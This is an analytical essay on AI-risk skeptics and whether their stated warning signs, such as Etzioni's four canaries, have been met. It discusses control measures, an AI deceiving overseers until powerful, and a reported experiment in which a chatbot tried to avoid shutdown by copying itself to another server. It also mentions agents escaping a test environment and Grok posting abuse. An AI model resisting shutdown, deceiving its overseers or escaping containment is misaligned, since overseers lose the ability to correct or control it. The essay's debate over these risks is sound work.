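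Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden shock because, after a technology is invented, somebody has to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to adapt to them. Factories had electric dynamos for decades before productivity rose much, because the gains came only when owners redesigned the whole building around the production line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

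Slow adoption gives people time to build controls, and Narayanan and Kapoor see many options between a perfectly aligned AI and a human who approves every decision. They say such a human either ends up approving decisions without scrutiny or loses out to a less careful competitor. The options they describe include audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset limit, actions that people can undo, and simple, reliable AI systems that watch over more capable ones. They also recommend "least privilege", the security principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. Most of these controls are outside the AI, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design.

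Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world to get more metal. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They call this deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. They also expect markets to help, pointing out that the cautious self-driving car company Waymo prospered, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

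The essay appeared after GPT-4 had reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam and discusses that result, so it can't show that Narayanan and Kapoor foresaw it. But it came three months before AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad, and they had already denied that such feats bring danger. They were also consistent when the news seemed to favor them. Interest in their thesis surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, but in their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, they told new sympathizers that they might have misunderstood the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor had never predicted that AI would stop improving, so a weak model didn't support them, and a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against them. Because they didn't treat the failure as support, they satisfy Yudkowsky's rule about evidence.

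### Calling it AGI and carrying on

The day after the essay appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen calmly conceded that AI had passed the biggest threshold. "I think it is AGI, seriously," he wrote of o3 in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He also wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", that people would take a long time to learn to use it properly, and that he didn't expect securities prices to move much. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, and that he didn't mind if others declined to call it AGI.

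Cowen didn't raise the bar for AGI, and if anything, other skeptics thought he had lowered it. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called his argument "half-assed", while Narayanan and Kapoor thought that calling o3 AGI wasn't crazy but revealed more about the term than about the model. Cowen also said that he had made the point about social effects before, so by his own account it wasn't a response to o3. But his post doesn't discuss catastrophe. Investors may have expected o3, as he believed, and it may have changed daily life very little, but a technology can be dangerous even if it is expected and spreads slowly. Cowen shows that someone can accept AGI without alarm, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would need to show that this is reasonable.

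### Would a capable AI want power?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is meant to work even if an AI wants to take over. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that it wouldn't want to. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence doesn't supply the goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favored those that tried to survive and reproduce. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others, so people now find it hard to imagine a great intelligence without ambition. AI never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason for it to have a survival instinct, or the urge to dominate that they thought such an instinct could produce.

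LeCun and Zador supported this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for access to mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and it is the males that sometimes compete. They concluded that the urge to dominate is more closely tied to testosterone than to intelligence. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper that examines the argument, draws the odd consequence that humans might have reason to fear evolved aliens from a distant galaxy but not the machines they build themselves.

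LeCun and Zador published this before any of the chatbots' successes, and it wasn't new even then. *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science excerpt from a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker, had already blamed fear of a "Robopocalypse" on a muddled idea of intelligence that owed much to Nietzsche's will to power. So LeCun had given this reason for calm years before language models began passing exams, and it didn't depend on AI staying unintelligent.

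But an AI might seek survival without any instinct for it. By LeCun and Zador's own definition, an intelligent system pursues goals, and people will give it some. A machine can't deliver the mail or cure cancer while it is switched off, so one that is good at planning may try to stay on to complete its task. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realize that it needs to survive. The example of elephants doesn't answer this objection, because a machine could have this reason to stay on whether or not it enjoys being in charge.

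Hinton's evidence is weaker than his logic. He described a chatbot that tried to avoid a shutdown, and he concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta's reporter found that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, given it an email saying that the company would shut it down for doing so, and spelled out how it might copy itself to another server. Because the scenario supplied the goal, the threat and the means of escape, we can learn little from it about how often an AI would look for these on its own.

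Even if LeCun and Zador are right about motives, they have ruled out only one kind of catastrophe. They expected armies to use AI as a weapon and thought that, at worst, superintelligent robots might fight a third world war. They took some comfort in expecting the robots to remain under human command. But a war under human command would be no better for the people it killed. Anyone who uses this argument to show that the conditional risk is low also needs a reason to think that people won't use such AI to destroy one another.

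### When the danger is that AI doesn't work

Gary Marcus, who dismissed Cowen's AGI day, has a different reason not to treat a passed test as the start of danger. He worries about unreliable AI with wide access. He explained this in a March 2023 essay on AI risk and AGI risk, just after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He thought language models had little to do with AGI, but he could still support this drastic precaution because his worry came partly from how far AI was from human intelligence.

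The linguist Emily Bender, one of the skeptics who Marcus says Cowen rarely mentions, had described a similar danger before chatbots became popular. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued that language models string words together without understanding them, and that readers supply the meaning. They described how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them". They worried that as software produced longer and more fluent text, readers would have fewer clues that it had made a mistake.

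If this is the danger, better performance on a test can increase or reduce it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to read 1,000 scans, and it gets 100 wrong. Doctors check every scan and catch 90 of the errors, so ten get through. The AI then improves and makes only 20 errors. If the doctors still check every scan and catch the same share of errors, only two get through, and the patients are safer. But if the doctors are impressed enough to stop checking, all 20 get through, twice as many as before the AI improved. A critic who cares about these patients would therefore learn very little from the AI's test score without knowing how the doctors had responded.

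Marcus's timing is a little awkward, since his essay came out in the same month as GPT-4, which passed some of his old tests. But his concern with reliability was older. In 2019 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published *Rebooting AI*, subtitled "Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust". Bender and her colleagues' paper also predates GPT-4, by two years. Both Marcus and Bender's group can fairly say that their alarm never depended on AI passing an exam.

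This defense is only partial, though. Someone who says that AI is dangerous because it is unreliable has not said what would happen if it became reliable, and she will need an opinion on that if AI stops making the mistakes she warned about. Marcus has partly given his, since he now doubts that anyone can align language models. But when he said in 2023 that extinction didn't much concern him "at least for now," his position depended on timing, and progress toward AGI weakens it.

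Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this concern about present harms. They think that if AI is normal technology, inequality, surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than rogue machines, because these harms come from people using AI to pursue their own interests. In a Jotwell review, a legal scholar adds that their argument gives no reason to oppose laws against misinformation, deepfakes or other harms of existing AI.

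### The careless adopter

The most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander and his colleagues published for the AI Futures Project later in 2025. They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and they argue that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at the wrong adopters. Hospitals are slow to buy tools that predict sepsis, but doctors can use AI without waiting for their hospitals. Alexander, who is a doctor, and his co-authors cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. After the social network X updated its chatbot Grok in July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

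Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their September guide that people confuse having access to AI with relying on it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They cited a different survey of doctors, in which most used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two surveys seem to have covered different things, and neither shows how often doctors follow advice they would otherwise have rejected.

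Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right to look at average use when assessing the economy, because economic growth depends on widespread adoption. But one reckless company or government might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Alexander and his co-authors say their scenario needs only AI laboratories, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Laboratories face little regulation and already use their newest models. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because they say it needs separate treatment, so their analysis can't justify calm about how armies use AI.

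They answered this in the same guide, saying that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that the safety case depends mainly on the claim that people can control AI without aligning it. So whether AI is safe depends on whether people can control the most capable systems, including the ones that spread fast. The slow spread of electricity, which takes up so much of the discussion, can't settle that question.

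Alexander and his co-authors agree that audits and access limits will work on AI at roughly human level, but doubt that they will work on anything much more capable. They borrow a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens: a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but if Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, wants your data, it will get it anyway. They compare Narayanan and Kapoor's controls to the password. They prefer alignment, which they compare to giving Mossad no reason to come after you. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any AI will have such an advantage over people, because they think people with AI tools will remain about as capable as AI alone at nearly everything that matters. If so, defenders will improve along with attackers. Alexander's team replies that this doesn't help if the defenders' AI is misaligned too.

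### Chess partners and germs

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the claim that people with AI can keep up with AI alone. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers. According to the essay, the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted that a chess player can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but said that chess rewards speed, which matters in few other jobs. In response, the essay cites predicting the shapes of proteins as a task where speed isn't the issue, and says that humans got stuck at about 40% accuracy while Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

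A supervisor who understands a decision less well than the AI that made it will struggle to know when to overrule it, and may become the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about. She can still refuse to give the AI access to anything dangerous, just as a weak chess player can unplug a chess computer. But if everyone can see that the AI's judgment is better than hers, she will be under more pressure to defer to it. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, capability doesn't automatically become power, but it gives people a reason to hand power over.

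The essay goes further and accuses them of shifting the goalposts when they argue that "intelligence" is too vague a concept to measure AI against. As a charge about danger, this fails because they had never named a level of intelligence that would alarm them, so they had no such condition to replace. They had also defended changing the tests of skill, comparing a researcher who reaches the top of one benchmark to a climber who reaches a false summit and sees the real one behind it. They could be wrong about intelligence, as the essay argues, without having gone back on anything.

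The best objection to this argument is about biological weapons. A terrorist who has the money and the will to kill people may lack only the knowledge of how to make a pathogen. If an AI supplies that knowledge, nobody has to give the AI any power, because the terrorist can carry out the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the internet spreads dangerous knowledge too, and that governments should restrict the materials and equipment whether or not the terrorist used a chatbot. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that such restrictions already work well enough. If they don't, an AI that becomes better at designing pathogens makes the world more dangerous as soon as the wrong person can use it. Capability leads to harm much more directly here than in a factory that first has to be rebuilt around the production line.

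### Could anything prove it wrong?

If no breakthrough counts against the normal-technology thesis, a critic may wonder whether anything could. Narayanan and Kapoor invited this suspicion by writing in September 2025 that their core claim was "almost tautological" to many readers and "very weak". Alexander and his co-authors complained that they couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to give even a rough date for transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the other side's worldview requires such dates and theirs doesn't.

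But a thesis that doesn't depend on how well AI does on exams can still be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor make several predictions that could turn out to be false: that organizations will adopt AI slowly for consequential tasks, that badly controlled AI will be bad for business, and that existing safeguards will catch systems that misbehave. They named the speed of adoption as a key thing to watch, and they conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

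They also predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They wrote that controlling AI would be much easier if they were right about the limits of its abilities, and especially if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. An AI that could persuade anyone of anything could, for example, persuade an auditor to sign a clean report. So by their own reasoning, an AI's success on at least some tests of skill ought to make them more worried.

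*AI is not normal technology* claims that both predictions are already failing, but its evidence doesn't establish this. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters by about 20%. The prediction was about trained people, especially teams of them. On persuasion, it cites an experiment in which GPT-4 won most of its debates with humans when it had personal information about them. But a person loses nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. They had said in advance that persuading people to give a £20 bonus to charity wouldn't settle the matter, since people often give to charity anyway. They admitted, though, that their wording was imprecise in places, for instance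 on how to treat a human forecaster's poor calibration, and a critic could reasonably ask them to fix this before the results come in.

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about how likely they think a catastrophe is. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. By contrast, they think more observation is unlikely to settle the probability of nuclear war. Alexander and his co-authors find the distinction incoherent, and note that skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Even if the distinction holds, it isn't a reason for calm, because better measurements might have shown that the asteroid was going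 to hit. Anyone who puts misalignment in the same category should be able to say what research would show that the risk isn't zero.

They have partly done this by planning to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system that would report when AI agents reach the capability needed to transform various fields. They describe such thresholds as "necessary but not always sufficient" for impact, and say that reaching them will put much more strain on their claims about other barriers. But if a capability is necessary for a certain harm, reaching it must make that harm at least somewhat more likely, unless the capability was already certain to arrive or the harm remains impossible. They can consistently keep their thesis after such a result, but they can't consistently say that it gave them no more reason to worry.

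The part of the thesis that gives advice is the hardest to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "as much a prescription as a prediction". Suppose that a bank gives an AI agent control of all its accounts, with no limits and nobody watching, and the agent loses everything. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly say that the bank had ignored their advice. But they had also predicted that businesses would have strong reasons not to do this, and the bank's decision would be evidence against that prediction. If many banks did the same, the prediction would look much worse, even though the losses would strengthen the case for the advice.

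## What named skeptics said would worry them, and what happened

A warning sign that someone published years ago is easier to check than advice, because anyone can look up the wording and see whether the event has happened. Critics quote three kinds of statements against skeptics, and what a skeptic should do when AI advances depends on which kind they made.

Some of these statements are explicit conditions for alarm. If AI meets one, the speaker should either start worrying or openly explain why the condition was a poor indicator of danger. Others are arguments about timing, which can stop applying as time passes, and the speaker then needs another reason for calm. The rest are claims about capability that don't mention danger, and a speaker who gets one wrong only has to admit the mistake.

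### Four canaries

Oren Etzioni's list of warning signs is the most useful case because he wrote it as a set of conditions and it is old enough to check. MIT Technology Review published it in February 2020, when he was running the Allen Institute for AI, in an article called "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He had grown tired of saying that superintelligence was a long way off and being asked how he knew it wouldn't come in five years. He wanted to put the question "on a more empirical footing", as he explained that October in *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), a conversation with John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), which published it. Etzioni called his warning signs canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground to warn them of bad air.

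He argued that an AI that plays Go or poker isn't a canary, because people do most of the work of framing the problem and designing the solution, and they need years to adapt a success to the next task. He also ruled out the full Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. He thought human-level AI would already exist by the time a machine passed it, and many computer scientists expected superintelligence to follow quickly. He therefore proposed four signs that would come earlier.

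One of the four canaries was an AI that formulates its own learning problems. Etzioni thought "machine learning" was a misleading name, since people choose the problem, decide how to represent it and label the examples, and the machine only finds statistical patterns in what they give it. He compared the machine to a baby penguin swallowing fish that its parents have caught and chewed. A teenager who wants to be independent of her parents, by contrast, decides to learn to drive, notices that she is bad at parallel parking and works on it. To match her, a machine would have to decide what to learn, label the data and write the loss function, the formula that measures its errors. Etchemendy thought this was the best of the four canaries.

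Another of Etzioni's canaries was the fully self-driving car. AI could fail badly in unusual situations, such as when someone in a wheelchair crosses the street. Etzioni favored putting limited self-driving cars on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but he said this canary would fall only when cars could drive as well as humans.

He also listed the AI doctor. AI could already read medical images with superhuman accuracy, but a doctor also interviews patients, weighs complications, consults colleagues and handles unexpected cases. Etzioni had already drawn this distinction in Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017), where he said that AI was at or near superhuman performance in reading images but had "a very long way to go" before it replaced doctors.

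Etzioni's remaining sign was a limited version of the Turing test. If Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic", he wrote, that would be a canary. He had told Alexa that his trophy wouldn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa replied that it didn't know that one. His sentence was a Winograd schema, which contains an ambiguous pronoun. One of Yudkowsky's panelists had picked this kind of sentence as too hard for AI. Etzioni found it hard to believe that an AI that couldn't work out what "it" meant was about to take over the world.

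Etzioni thought that if a canary collapsed, people would still have "ample time" to design robust off-switches and to identify red lines that AI must not cross. Until then, he thought, talk of the end of the world only distracted people from existing problems, such as AI's effect on jobs and its risk of discriminating in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. He quoted Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, who had compared worrying about AI turning evil to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said Ng was "entirely correct" until the canaries started dying.

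The word "until" makes the list a condition for alarm, because it implies that Ng will no longer be entirely correct once the canaries start dying. So Etzioni stated conditions in advance and tied them to danger, which satisfies half of the four-part test. But he said only that it would be time to start building safeguards when a canary fell, not that he would be frightened, which is a weaker commitment than critics may assume. One canary would be enough, though, because he wrote "if and when a canary" collapses.

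### How much time is ample?

People worried about AI replied within weeks and mostly accepted Etzioni's signs. In *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a point-by-point reply posted on LessWrong in early 2020, a reader agreed that human-level AI would be near once a machine could formulate its own learning problems, do a doctor's job or hold a substantive dialogue. But the reader objected that waiting for these signs left no time to prepare. Etzioni had looked for signs that superintelligence was "around the corner", then promised ample time after they appeared. The reader compared this to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak starts to spread.

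Etzioni's advice to wait depends on there being "ample" time, but he gave no number of years, so nobody can check whether he was right. Suppose the safeguards take ten years to build, and Etzioni is 80% sure that the gap between the first canary and human-level AI will be longer than that. Waiting for the first canary would then carry a 20% chance of running out of time, which is a good reason to start earlier. To justify waiting, he has to be nearly certain that the gap is long or the work quick, or think that early work would be useless.

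Etzioni had argued against this kind of reasoning. He thought that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, wanted people to plan for very unlikely disasters as though they were inevitable. Etzioni likened this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should act as if God exists because the loss from being wrong would be infinite. He pointed out that infinite losses can justify anything, since one can also imagine a god who sends people to hell for every Christian act. The LessWrong reader replied that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon might be small but was much higher than the chance of a car accident today, and that nobody calls wearing a seatbelt Pascal's wager. The reader's argument is better unless the probability is absurdly small, and a one-in-five chance of running out of time certainly isn't.

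One commenter pointed out that language models were already improving on the Winograd test, one of the proposed warning signs. GPT-2 had raised the best score by a language model from 63% to 71%, closing more than a quarter of the gap to the human score of about 92%. Another commenter doubted that a human-level score would mean much, because developers can target such a rigid format and raise the score without improving the model's understanding.

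By October 2020 the much larger GPT-3 was out, and Etzioni told Etchemendy that no canary had fallen. He didn't think GPT-3 understood a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He also compared the excitement to that over the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic. It had made human-level intelligence seem close, but half a century later no one had achieved it.

He did add one demand in that conversation. He said that if someone asked him to run a true Turing test, he would give the machine the whole SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay, before any chat about movies or the weather. This demand applied to the full Turing test, which he had already placed beyond the canaries. He was explaining how he would run a test that other people run carelessly, and he changed none of his four signs.

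### Which canaries have fallen

Etzioni's conversational canary is dead by any ordinary reading of what he wrote. A writer for the Israeli news site ynet observed in *החזון של אורקל* ("Oracle's vision") that ChatGPT can hold personal conversations in which people sometimes forget they are talking to a machine. That is weak evidence because, as Etchemendy pointed out, programs can fool people by changing the subject. But Etzioni asked for a substantive dialogue, and an AI that Tyler Cowen thought could beat people on a vast array of topics can surely manage one on a single topic. To require now that the machine also really understand the conversation would replace Etzioni's condition with a harder one.

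Self-driving cars are harder to judge. The same ynet writer noted that driverless cars already pick up passengers, drop them off and find a place to park. But Etzioni had foreseen this intermediate stage and said that limited self-driving cars wouldn't count, even if they reduced accidents. He didn't say whether "human-level driving" meant driving as safely as a person on a company's chosen routes or handling any road that a person could. His distinction between limited and full self-driving suggests he meant any road, in which case a taxi service in some cities isn't enough.

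Most of the evidence that AI can formulate its own learning problems comes from people who sell AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that progress had accelerated sharply, partly because AI was getting better at helping to build its next generation. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced that superintelligence "is arriving", but in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* he describes the automation of AI research as something that forthcoming models could do. An AI that helps with research depends less on people, but Etzioni's warning sign was an AI that decides for itself what is worth learning, and that seems to have been only partly met. The LessWrong reader, who was much more worried than Etzioni, guessed in 2020 that it would probably not be met for another ten years, which now looks much less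 safe a guess.

The AI doctor hasn't arrived. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cited in 2025, few doctors asked a chatbot even for a second opinion, a much smaller role than running the clinic. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, told a conference covered by ynet that most cancers would disappear within five to ten years, but even he said only that robots might one day be able to cut out just the cancerous cells.

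This canary could also go unnoticed. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, pointed out that AI might become able to do the work of a driver or a doctor but stay out of use because of safety concerns. If a hospital refused to employ an AI doctor out of caution, its refusal would be very weak evidence about how close human-level AI was. Englander also noted that if self-driving cars and AI doctors do come into practical use, their makers will already have had to solve smaller versions of the safety problem, though these solutions may not work on more powerful AI.

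Etzioni asked for only one canary, so AI has met his condition, and the time he called ample has already started. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported in September 2026 that superintelligence could emerge within one to ten years, according to the AI Futures Project. If that is right and the time started with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it will last about five to fourteen years in total. The forecast comes from people who are very worried, and superintelligence remains hypothetical. But five years would not be ample for anything that governments have to agree on.

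### What Etzioni has said since

Etzioni is still calm about the machines themselves. Early in 2026, in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he rejected Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman's claim that people were witnessing the birth of a new digital species. AI agents are "power tools", Etzioni said, "but still tools working on our behalf". He complained that "we haven't achieved artificial reliability" and that an agent may save him an hour and a half on one request but produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

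Etzioni's last remark was about how useful agents are. He didn't say that he would worry once they became reliable, though a critic might think he had moved the goalpost from conversation to reliability. In the same interview, he worried about things that unreliable agents can already do. He called Moltbook, a social network for bots that attracted 1.6 million agents over a weekend, a "security nightmare" because the agents ran on people's own computers, had access to private information and read text that anyone could have planted on the site. He also feared that thousands of agents might flood local elections with fake media.

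In October 2026, Etzioni described a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the writers he had been answering in 2020. Etzioni (2026) writes in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. He told the moderator, Rikki Schlott, that he worried more about human stupidity than about artificial intelligence. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, she quotes him as "terrified" of what the democratic process might do with a technology people don't understand, especially when fear drives the rules.

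Limits on access are close to the red lines that he had said people should draw once a canary fell. But his support for regulation is weak evidence that he was responding to the canary, because he had already published proposals for regulating AI in 2017 and 2018, when none of the four canaries had fallen. He had expressed doubts about catastrophe even earlier, in a 2014 essay titled "AI Won't Exterminate Us — it Will Empower Us".

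The charge of moving the goalposts therefore fails against Etzioni. He stated a condition and tied it to danger, and AI met it, but he does not set a harder one in any of these later remarks. A stronger complaint is that he has not said which canaries he thinks have fallen, or whether he still thinks the remaining time is ample. He offered the canaries as a way to end an argument that neither side could win by speculating, and they can do that only if someone reports the result. His answers would settle most of what is left of the dispute.

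### Too early to worry

Four years before he proposed the canaries, Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 answers, a 41% response rate. Nobody said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

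Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni hadn't asked the experts about any threat. Bostrom had asked about it in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be on balance bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was counted among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could have used the same data to announce that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

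They also objected to dismissing a risk because it was decades away. By that logic, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, which also lay decades ahead. Experts can also be wrong about which dangers are distant. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within 24 hours Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Etzioni's response was short and gracious. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, said that everyone agreed on the need for data, and left the remaining disagreement to be settled with time.

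Anyone who answered "more than 25 years" in the 2016 survey was predicting a date after 2041, and may yet be right. But Etzioni was calm because he thought the danger was more than 25 years away. Counted from 2026, that would be after 2051. The forecasts that Helen Toner collected in 2025 are earlier than that, as is Ege Erdil's date for the automation of remote work, though both concern something short of superintelligence. People who accept such dates can no longer use Etzioni's argument, even if AI never passes another test. The argument is still open to those who expect to wait until 2060, but they have to answer the objection about climate change.

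The claim that few experts are worried has also held up poorly. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, says that the median AI researcher in surveys by AI Impacts sees "something like a 10% chance" that AI kills everyone if people keep building it. Scher is a campaigner giving a rough figure, and people disagree about what such surveys measure, but AI Impacts did ask researchers about the threat.

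Between 2016 and 2020, Etzioni replaced a date with four canaries. This could be called moving his own goalpost, but he doesn't fail the test, because nothing had met the earlier condition by 2020 and he explained the change. The change was also an improvement, since people can observe a car driving itself but can't observe whether superintelligence is 24 or 26 years away.

Ng's comparison with Mars is an argument about timing, but it gives no date. Mars has no people, so overpopulation there must be a long way off. It would be a more pressing concern if Mars had a few thousand settlers and a fast-growing population, and Ng didn't say when AI would reach that stage. He therefore set no goalpost that he could later have moved. Etzioni proposed one when he said that Ng was right until the canaries started dying, but that commits only Etzioni. The LessWrong reader made a separate objection,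 that people who worry about AI expect it to become very competent at pursuing badly specified goals, not to turn evil. If the reader is right, Ng's comparison addressed the wrong worry, however far away the danger was.

Yann LeCun's lack of worry about an AI takeover depends less on how soon advanced AI arrives. He argues that language models are a dead end, and if one reached human-level intelligence, he would have to admit a large mistake about capability. But TVW reports that he considers the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown and thinks "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger, because AI will control what information people see. That danger grows as more people use AI, so rapid progress would give him more reason to worry about it. He would worry about a takeover only if he gave up his view that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and a shorter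 timeline alone gives him no reason to do that.

### An assistant that works out of the box

Arvind Narayanan's thesis that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on its abilities stalling. Still, in a 2025 conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he said he would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is an unusually useful statement from a skeptic because it has a deadline and describes a product that ordinary people could buy and try.

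The words "out of the box" matter because Narayanan expects AI to become general only slowly, after people have used it widely and its makers have learned from the failures. An assistant that could book a trip, dispute a bill and organize a move for a stranger on its first day would suggest that AI can skip this stage, but one that did the same things after a year of adjustment in one company would fit his view.

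Such an assistant did not exist by early 2026, if Etzioni's experience is typical. He co-founded a company that makes AI agents, so he has reason to praise them, but he found that they could handle one request and fail at another that was almost the same. He said they worked when given small, specific workflows. Agents may have improved since then, and Narayanan's deadline is the end of the year, so it is too soon to say that the condition won't be met.

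The condition is also about pace. Narayanan said that he would change his view of how quickly general AI is coming, which a person can do without expecting a catastrophe. A critic who quotes the remark as a promise to join the people warning of extinction is therefore overstating it. But Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption to give people time to build controls. If a general assistant arrived early and millions of people gave it access to their bank accounts and email that same month, there would be much less time. So if the condition is met, Narayanan should also become somewhat more worried about control, or explain why the controls don't need the time.

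If the assistant misses the deadline and appears in March 2027, Narayanan could say that it came too late to count. That would be defensible, since the date is part of his condition, but only barely. An event that would have changed his mind significantly in December should change it nearly as much three months later.

### Wrong about ability, and calm for other reasons

The psychologist Steven Pinker is harder to assess because the evidence against him comes from an angry opponent. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Scott Alexander wrote that at each new version of GPT since about 2019, Pinker seemed to have thought it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. If that is accurate, Pinker has been wrong about capability several times in a row and should say so. But Alexander was annoyed enough to joke that he would prefer a duel to a debate, and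 his summary can't show what Pinker predicted. Applying the four-part test requires Pinker's own words from each date.

Even if Alexander is right, Pinker's calm may not have depended on those predictions. In the letter Alexander was answering, Pinker objected that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that grows from animals to people to all-knowing machines. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point AI will surpass people. Both could be right, because an AI more intelligent than any person might still have to wait six weeks for bacteria to grow in an experiment. Pinker would then have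 to show that such delays are enough to keep people safe, a question about danger that is still unsettled after every GPT release so far.

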